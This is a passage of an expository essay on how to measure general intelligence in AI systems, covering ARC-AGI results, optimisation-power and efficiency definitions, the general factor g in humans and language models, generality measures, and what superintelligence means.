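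Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public without training. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) replaced the grid puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. These are some of the November 2026 scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

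| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The best models have caught up with people on all three versions of ARC-AGI, and they did so within months on the third. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. Inkling 2 Small is close to the leaders on the first version but fails almost completely on the third, so learning a rule from examples doesn't guarantee that a system can work out an unfamiliar game on its own.

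ARC-AGI-3 also measures how fast a player learns. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as humans. Showing that AI has skill but can't learn efficiently would now take a different kind of task.

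The score depends heavily on what the model can remember. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning between moves. A success-based definition can easily account for this difference, because it treats the model with each kind of memory as a separate system.

Chollet's definition is harder to apply to these results. He wrote in 2019 that a system with more built-in knowledge than the test is designed for shouldn't take it, and today's models have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Counting actions measures experience inside a game but not the knowledge the model started with, so nobody knows what $P$ should be. In practice, ARC-AGI-3 measures success at new tasks, with time to learn inside each one and extra credit for learning quickly, which is the test the reply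 to Chollet recommends.

The games are still a narrow sample of new tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* describes the design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so the early gap between people and machines came partly from how the designers chose the tasks. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize gives this as one reason for not calling Astra an AGI, although it defines AGI by the efficiency of learning.

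### Dividing success by its cost

A test like this can show that N learns in ten tries, but not whether each try takes a warehouse of computers or whether N has spent years practising on similar tasks. Chollet counts the practice but leaves out computation, time and energy, though he says that others could add them. Yudkowsky includes resources in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

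*Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky published in 2008, starts with a list of possible outcomes, ranked by how much the system prefers them. We count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target the system has hit. The optimisation power in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

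Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders. If only alphabetical order will do, reaching it takes about 21.8 bits. Reaching any of the best thousand orders takes about 11.8 bits, since each halving of the number of acceptable orders adds one bit.

This treats every order as equally likely beforehand. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the assumption explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing. If there was already an even chance that a librarian would sort the shelf, sorting it ourselves adds only one bit. The result depends on the choice of default, much as a score across a task distribution depends on the choice of weights.

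The bits also don't measure how hard the target was to find. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, reaching the top of a single hill and finding the highest of many peaks can require the same number of bits, though the second is usually harder. Yudkowsky treats effort separately, which is why "efficient" and "cross-domain" are in the definition. Deep Blue hits very small targets, but only in chess. Evolution works in many domains and has produced both bees and beavers, but it needs enormous numbers of real trials to solve problems that a person could think through.

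In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Taken literally, this favours systems that do almost nothing. A thermostat that picks the better of two settings achieves one bit, perhaps with one unit of energy. A system that uses 100 units to hit a target of one in a billion billion achieves about 60 bits, so its ratio is lower. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense and proposed a production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes. This is better because we could report what a system achieves with one dollar, ten dollars and a thousand dollars, without having to rank the thermostat first.

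We would still have to decide what counts as a resource. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game before bonuses, but it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. A model that cost $1 per game would be about 13 times cheaper than a person if we count pay, but about 1,500 times more expensive if we count only energy. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* suggests that something is a resource only if the system could have used it for something else it wanted. That is sensible, but it means that two systems with different goals may have different resources even if they use the same computer.

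Yudkowsky also suggests dividing by the amount of optimisation that went into making the system, which raises the same problem as Chollet's priors. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the program has to find good moves in every game. Deep Blue looks very inefficient if we count all of that programming against one game, but spread over a million games, the amount per game is tiny. Evolution shaped human brains over a far longer period, and Chollet treats the knowledge we are born with as a fair starting point, without counting the optimisation that produced it. That is reasonable for a comparison with humans, but it isn't a neutral way to count the work that went into a system.

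### Dropping the word "intelligence"

Dhar and colleagues would avoid these disputes by no longer trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind tests like ARC-AGI: that we want systems that do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks shows whether we have succeeded, and that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They keep only the first. As evidence, they show that models with higher ARC-AGI scores weren't reliably better at practical tasks such as extracting information from text, or on LMArena, a ranking of models based on which answers people prefer.

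This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chollet designed his test to depend as little as possible on acquired knowledge. Its scores therefore shouldn't correlate closely with scores on tests that reward knowledge or pleasant answers. The evidence does show that an ARC-AGI score alone isn't enough to choose a model for office work.

Their replacement is also less clear than they suggest. Expected success may not show whether a system fails at easy tasks or hard ones, so they add a second measure, generality, which is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across the scale of difficulty. Suppose one system succeeds at every task up to difficulty 1 and another at every task up to difficulty 10, and both fail at everything harder. Their formula gives the first a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 0.1, although the second can do everything the first can and much more.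 Like Goertzel's measure of breadth, generality makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

Measured breadth also doesn't settle whether to choose M or N. A company that will only ever need the original 100 tasks, with one try at each, should choose M, even if someone calls N more intelligent. If its work keeps changing and mistakes do little harm, it should choose N. Dhar and colleagues can agree with both choices, since they want the tasks in a test to represent the intended use. But a company often has to predict how a system will do at untested work, which requires assuming that success at some tasks helps predict success at others.

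## Whether success at some tasks predicts success at others

If success at some tasks predicts success at others, the choice of weights matters much less, because people who weight the tasks differently will still rank most systems in the same order.

### Adding up correlated scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they don't tend to move together. Suppose one examiner tests a group of systems on $k$ tasks, another tests the same systems on $k$ different tasks, and each adds up every system's scores. Suppose also that the scores on any two tasks have a correlation of $r$.

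We can scale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, which makes the covariance of any two tasks $r$. There are $k^2$ ways to pair a task from one set with a task from the other, so the covariance of the two totals is $k^2r$. The variance of each total is $k$ from the single tasks plus $k(k-1)r$ from the pairs within the set. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

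$$\frac{k^2r}{k+k(k-1)r}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

| Tasks in each set | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Adding up scores across tasks partly cancels out what is peculiar to each task and accumulates what the tasks have in common. If the scores follow a bell curve, two examiners whose totals correlate at 0.81 will agree about which of two systems is better roughly 80% of the time. If each examiner used only one task, and their scores correlated at 0.3, they would agree about 60% of the time.

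These examiners disagree about weights in an extreme way, since they have no tasks in common. Suppose instead that two examiners use the same ten tasks, with $r = 0.3$, but one gives double weight to the first five and the other to the last five. Their totals correlate at 0.96.

Whether success at one kind of task predicts success at another depends on the correlations between tasks of different kinds. If ten language tasks correlate with one another at 0.3, and so do ten physical tasks, but no language task correlates with any physical one, the two totals are uncorrelated. Adding more tasks that follow the same pattern won't make one total predict the other, and rankings by overall score will depend heavily on the weight given to physical tasks.

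### General intelligence in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and explained it by a single general intelligence, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. As a statistic, *g* is a single general factor that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. Researchers often find it by computing the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible.

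In people, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. If $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

The average correlation between human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, so with ten tests, the share of variance attributed to *g* is 51% to 55%. A small battery can make *g* look more important than it is, because even if the tests are uncorrelated, the share is 10% with ten tests, 25% with four and 50% with two.

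Different batteries of tests produce much the same *g*. Krakauer cites a study in which the *g* factors from independently made batteries correlated at more than 0.95, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* concludes that people's ranking doesn't depend much on which battery they take. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* also predicts school results, job performance, income and health. This evidence is important because employers care about work that wasn't in the test.

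Some sets of tests measure *g* better than others. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* warns that a small set often measures it poorly, and that a battery full of knowledge questions may produce a different factor from one full of reasoning puzzles. The choice of tests also affects individual scores. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* compared IQ scores that the same people got from different sets of subtests, and found correlations from 0.76 to 0.95. Even at 0.95, a person's two scores differed by 3.7 points on average, and a correlation of 0.76 implies an average difference of about eight. Changing the tests hardly affects the order of a large group, but it can easily change which of two similar people scores higher.

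*Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (Fix, 2021) makes the more basic objection that IQ tests leave out music, sport, social skill and most of what people do, so the choice of tests decides who counts as intelligent. Fix also argues that people's average scores would become more alike as tasks were added. In his model, which assumes that abilities at different tasks are unrelated, the differences almost vanish as the number of tasks rises towards 10,000.

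That follows only if the correlations are zero. If all tasks correlate at 0.3, the spread in average scores never falls below about 55% of the spread on a single task, because the variance of the average approaches $r$ times the variance on a single task. Fix accepts that abilities correlate and offers a second model, in which each task correlates at 0.99 with the next one in a long line. But if nothing else connects the tasks, two tasks 100 places apart correlate at 0.37, and two tasks 500 places apart correlate at less than 0.01. Human test scores don't seem to follow this pattern, since people with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills and memory. But nobody has tested people on the full range of human activity, so we know much less about how *g* relates to music or sport.

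### Correlations without a general ability

Spearman's explanation is the natural one, but Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities, and being good at one of them tells us nothing about the others. Each test draws at random on half of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Two tests will then have about 25 small abilities in common. If each small ability has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50 and the covariance between them is about 25, so they correlate at about

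$$\frac{25}{50}=0.5.$$

If each test uses a share $p$ of the small abilities, two tests correlate at about $p$. If ten tests each used half of the abilities, the first component would account for 55% of the variance, which is within the usual range for human test batteries. Large batteries would also agree with each other, because a total over many random tests is close to a total over all 100 abilities. Two sets of forty such tests would correlate at 0.98, so agreement between batteries is not evidence for Spearman's theory over Thomson's.

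*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that, on Thomson's account, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but nobody seems able to make such tests. Even a vocabulary question requires memory, attention and reading.

Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. A child who reads well picks up more general knowledge, which makes both reading and word problems in mathematics easier. By adulthood these abilities correlate, although no single ability produced them all. On this view *g* is an index, like the average price of a basket of goods, and doesn't cause the scores it summarises.

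Which explanation is right may not matter for predicting success at new tasks, as long as those tasks draw on the same abilities as the tests. It matters more for improving a system. Raising *g* would improve performance at everything if Spearman is right, but if Thomson is right, training one small ability helps only with tasks that use it.

### The same analysis for AI models

Researchers have repeated this kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, instead of mental tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics were all positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general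 factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people.

The correlations were high partly because the tests were unusually reliable. Some had thousands of questions, and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also very similar. All were verbal, and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Three measured knowledge and correlated at 0.98 or more with one another, so they were almost one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac left out some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, which may have raised the correlations slightly.

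Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they aren't sure it is intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued that language models may show achievement rather than intelligence, since their training may have covered the material on the tests. Finding a general factor can't settle this, because scores would also correlate if some models had memorised more of everything than others.

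Later studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small gap suggests that, among the kinds of tasks researchers test, success at one kind is a good predictor of success at another.

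If one number captures most of what benchmarks measure, we can use it to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and $\alpha_b=2$ they would score 31% and 79%.

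Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. It had been fitted to those same scores, which is easier than predicting new ones. In a harder test, they used some models to estimate how capability relates to METR's time horizons, then predicted the horizons of the other models. These predictions explained 85% of the variance.

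They say that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. The scale also has the same boundary problem as our conversation example, because splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounted for only about half of the variance in a broad collection of benchmarks. The second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at working independently on a computer but weak at vision and mathematics. Claude models scored highest, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

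Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with an earlier analysis that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

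Krakauer thinks the general factor in AI has peaked. He collected scores for 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so most of the analysis uses only four or five benchmarks. These are the results for the four benchmarks with the most complete data.

| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
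| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all began by building larger models in much the same way, then specialised in reasoning, coding and tool use. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance would produce. With seven models, the first component accounted for 64% or more of the variance in one trial out of twenty. This would happen more often with four models, so the figure for four is compatible with either a strong general factor or none.

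A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support because both periods had seven models, though that is still a small sample. The fall could also have a cause other than specialisation. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score above 90%, and this tends to lower correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed. In all of his analyses, chance could explain the size of the second factor.

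After removing the general factor from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But subtracting what the benchmarks have in common can produce negative correlations even without trade-offs, because a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If each model's remaining scores on the five benchmarks add up to zero, and the scores vary equally across benchmarks, the average correlation is exactly −0.25.

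The differences between pairs are more informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and 0.53 between school mathematics and programming. Smaller groups of abilities may well exist beneath the general factor, as they do in people, though this result comes from only 19 models.

### Why models' scores rise together

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models also improve over time, so their scores on any two benchmarks will correlate if the models in the sample were released at very different dates. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on school mathematics and 72% on difficult science questions. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.58 between them ($\sqrt{0.47\times0.72}$), even if the two abilities had nothing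 else in common.

Release date explains some, but not all, of the correlation between benchmark scores. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the average correlation on the five benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Newer models tend to score higher across the benchmarks, but some models also tend to score higher than others released at the same time.

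In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects a language model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). His statistical model, in which size affects several separate capabilities, fits the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicts scores on new benchmarks better than a method that uses principal components of benchmark scores in place of size.

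Kearns treats the link with size as a problem because he wants to measure abilities, not a design choice. But if making a model larger improves its performance at very different tasks, success at one does predict success at another. This doesn't help us choose between two models of the same size, though. For that, we would need to know whether the one that is better at mathematics is also better at writing.

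Shared origins can also produce correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. A sample of 591 models may therefore contain much less independent evidence than a sample of 591 people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tried to account for this in data on more than 4,000 models by controlling for each model's size, type of training and submitter, and still found a strong general factor.

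The models' ranking by this factor correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard. Only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%. As with IQ scores, the scoring method has little effect on the overall order but a large effect on who comes first, which is often what people want to know.

Targeted training is harder to rule out. Epoch AI describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but success at a task nobody had trained for would be likely only in the deep one.

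Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Inkling 2 Small's results are another reason to doubt that success at one task predicts success at another, since it succeeded on ARC-AGI-1 but failed on ARC-AGI-3. The best models, however, did well on both.

Targeted training can also hide a general factor. If one developer prepares its models for a particular benchmark and another doesn't, the ranking will partly reflect preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models differently, but the rankings agreed much more closely after every model had some training on the task before the test. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from differences in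 how familiar the models were with the tasks.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that can't have been in their training data, and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data included. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring how much each copy improves at the skills it wasn't trained on.

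### Differences between systems and the range of one system

A strong general factor doesn't show that any particular system can do a wide range of tasks. If three programs score 1%, 2% and 3% on each of a hundred tasks, a single factor accounts for all the variation between them, but they fail at almost everything. A thousand identical copies of a system that scored 99% on every task would have no general factor, because their scores wouldn't differ. So the existence of *g* in people doesn't settle whether LeCun or Hassabis is right about how general human intelligence is.

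We also can't infer from *g* how one person's mind works. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports that the way one person's scores on different tasks varied together from day to day didn't match the way scores varied together across people. For example, someone can be better than average at both memory and reasoning without the two rising and falling together from one day to the next.

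Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have also found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer. Dogs that do well on one test, for example, tend to do well on others. This doesn't show how a dog compares with a person or a chess program, and a general factor among language models doesn't show how they compare with people either.

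## Whether intelligences can be ranked, and what superintelligence then means

An agent that is fairly good at every task can have the same average score as one that is perfect at most tasks and useless at one. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives an example with five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
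| Patchy agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Most people would call the steady agent more general, and its scores have a variance of 0.002, against 0.16 for the patchy agent. Hernández-Orallo rejects low variance as a definition of generality because tasks differ in difficulty, and we should expect any agent to do better at easy tasks than at hard ones. If task 3 is far harder than the others, the patchy agent does badly on it because it has reached its limit, not because it has a strange gap in its abilities.

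### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo therefore gives each task a difficulty, $h$, and sets a pass mark, such as 0.7. If $\psi(h)$ is the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent passes, then

$$\text{capability}=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad \text{spread}=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\text{capability}^2}.$$

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that passes every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite, whatever that difficulty is. This definition improves on the version Dhar and colleagues use, which gave a lower score to the system that could do more.

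Suppose each of the five tasks takes up one unit of the difficulty scale. The patchy agent's capability is then 4, whichever task it fails. Its spread is 0 if it fails the hardest task, 2 if it fails the middle one and about 2.8 if it fails the easiest. The steady agent passes all five tasks if the pass mark is 0.7, so it has a capability of 5 and perfect generality. If the pass mark is 0.9, it passes none and its capability is 0.

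Changing the difficulty scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose we measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person, starting at one minute. X passes every task of up to 10 minutes and nothing longer, while Y passes half the tasks at every length up to 30 minutes. If we count in minutes, X has a capability of 9 and Y has 14.5. If we count each doubling of the time as one step, X has 3.3 and Y has 2.5. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that rescaling changes capability, and thinks some scales make more sense than others. Still, choosing a scale means choosing how much weight to give tasks of each difficulty.

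Another problem is that tasks hard for people may be easy for machines. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate didn't fall as projects got longer. A machine with that pattern has low generality if we measure difficulty in human hours, even if it completes every task up to some limit on a difficulty scale suited to machines.

### Averages that punish weak spots

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, leaves difficulty out and changes how we average the scores. The generalised mean of $n$ scores is

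$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. The lower $p$ is, the more a low score lowers the result. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of all $n$ scores multiplied together. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The steady agent has a geometric mean of 0.80 and the patchy agent has 0.

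Fourati applies this to the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 scores 58% when $p$ is 1, 50% when it is 0.5, 16% when it is 0, and about zero when it is −0.5 or −1. Fourati recommends averaging the score over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

These figures depend on how zeros are handled, which no test could settle. GPT-5 scored zero at storing new memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. It gets 16% only because Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million. Replacing zeros with one in a thousand would give GPT-5 about 31%, and using one in a trillion would give it 4%. The measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest domain. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54%.

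Fourati points out that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. That is weak evidence, because we could instead have compared it with GPT-5's score of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

The better argument for penalizing weak spots is that some jobs need every ability at once. If a job has five parts, one for each task, and the chances of success are independent, the steady agent completes it 33% of the time and the patchy agent never does. But we can add such jobs to the task distribution and take an ordinary average. If these jobs make up half the work and single tasks make up the rest, the steady agent scores 0.56 and the patchy agent 0.40. This seems better than choosing a value of $p$, because we can find out how much work needs several abilities at once. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

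### Ranking without weights

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. The dominant agent has at least as high an expected success under any weights, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5 on the ten domains. If neither agent dominates, some weights favour one and other weights favour the other. The steady and patchy agents tie when all five tasks count equally. The steady agent wins if task 3 counts for more than each of the others, and the patchy agent wins if it counts for less.

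Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, and the number grows as we add tasks. Suppose one system has a 95% chance of beating another on each task, independently of the rest. The chance that it wins every task, and so dominates the other, is 60% with ten tasks but 0.6% with a hundred. Hernández-Orallo describes a competition for programs that play many different video games, in which the best program varied from game to game.

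Dominance becomes common again if agents are very general. If two agents each pass every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it, the one with the higher limit passes every task that the other does. This holds only if tasks have the same order of difficulty for both agents, which is doubtful for a person and a machine.

### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should stop looking for a scale of intelligence. They criticise the linear model, which puts narrow systems such as chess programs below humans, AGI level with humans and superintelligence far above them. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially also rely on this model, because exponential growth requires a single quantity to measure.

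Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general if the range of goals and environments is broader. They argue that the number of possible goals and environments is enormous, that a system can be good at some and bad at others, and that there is no uniquely correct way to sort them into types or weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, they claim, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

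Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to make the problem worse because it will be a "strange intelligence", one with a pattern of abilities and failures unlike that of a typical person. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs, and AI is stranger than either because it did not evolve and has no body to feed. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far surpasses people at some things and falls well short at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such systems are much more likely than AI that beats us at nearly everything.

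Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no uniquely correct scale of intelligence, but we may still be able to rank some intelligences. City size has no uniquely correct measure either, since we could use population, area or economy. Tokyo is bigger than Oxford by all three, but whether it is bigger than New York may depend on which we choose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If that ranking holds across different metrics, others might too.

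In the five-task example, people can disagree about scores but agree about the ranking. Suppose task 3 has weight $w$ and the other four share the rest equally. The steady agent then scores 0.8 whatever $w$ is, and the patchy agent scores $1-w$. People who think task 3 deserves between 5% and 15% of the weight will score the patchy agent between 0.85 and 0.95, but all of them will rank it first. To show that a ranking is useless, a critic has to find weights that reverse it and that a reasonable person might choose.

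Chilson and Schwitzgebel also assume that different skills are poorly correlated. This is doubtful, because scores on different tests tend to be positively correlated both among people and among AI models. But correlations within each group don't help us compare a model with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest for that comparison, because the model may be far ahead at mathematics and far behind at handling objects, and reasonable people weight those skills very differently.

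### Bostrom's definition

The usual definition of superintelligence avoids some of these problems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This comes close to requiring dominance by a wide margin. The definition doesn't need weights, and a Model Y could reverse the ranking only by weighting the few exceptions heavily.

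Defining superintelligence as far surpassing people in "virtually all" domains requires a list of domains, and whether a system qualifies can depend on how we divide them. Suppose a system far surpasses people in nine domains out of ten. If we split the tenth into five smaller domains, the system has five exceptions out of 14, or 36%. If we instead split each of the other nine into five, it has one exception out of 46, or about 2%.

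The words "of interest" make the list depend on what people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this kind of human-centred standard unprincipled. They point out that people can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and that we would fail at almost everything in deep space. That is a good reason not to treat our list as a neutral measure of intelligence. But if we want to know what a machine could do in our world, it makes sense to use domains that matter to us.

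Bostrom's definition also leaves unclear which humans the system has to surpass. No single person is the best at both chess and surgery, so a system could beat each person in most domains and still lose to the best specialist in every domain. Bostrom treats matching humanity's combined ability as a later stage than matching one person. A claim that superintelligence is near could therefore mean several things, even if everyone agreed on the domains.

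### Whether AI has to become human-like first

On the linear model, a machine that starts below human level must reach human level before it can exceed it. Schneider argues that superintelligence doesn't have to come after "strict AGI", her term for a system that nobody could tell apart from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree. They point out that climbers may take different paths up a mountain but all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to the summit, whereas intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

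Suppose an AI overtakes people in one of ten domains each year, and needs one more year to exceed them greatly in that domain. When it reaches human level in the tenth domain, it already greatly exceeds people in the other nine, so its profile of abilities is never like a person's. If nine out of ten counts as "virtually all", the AI becomes superintelligent on the day it first matches people at everything. If it never reaches human level in the tenth domain, it still becomes superintelligent.

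This matters to anyone who plans to wait for human-like AI before preparing for superintelligence. Real progress is less regular than this, and an AI could still have a human-like profile at some point. But current models are already far ahead of people in some domains and behind in others, so we shouldn't count on it.

### What a failure on an easy task proves

Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. Critics conclude that the classifier hasn't really learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers responded consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see.

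Failing one task lowers a system's expected success by no more than that task's weight. The failure can stop the system from dominating people across all tasks, but the system can still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because his definition allows exceptions. A failure may also be evidence about how the system will do on other tasks. A person who can't count to ten probably can't do algebra, but we know this from experience with people, and it may not be true of a machine.

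How someone found the failure also matters. If a system fails five out of 100 easy tasks chosen at random, it probably fails about 5% of easy tasks. If critics had to try a million easy tasks to find five failures, those failures hardly affect its average score. They could still be important if opponents choose the tasks, as the players who found reliable ways to beat OpenAI Five did. Attackers can search for a rare failure and then trigger it repeatedly, and the comparison with optical illusions shouldn't make us less worried about that.

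### The room above human level

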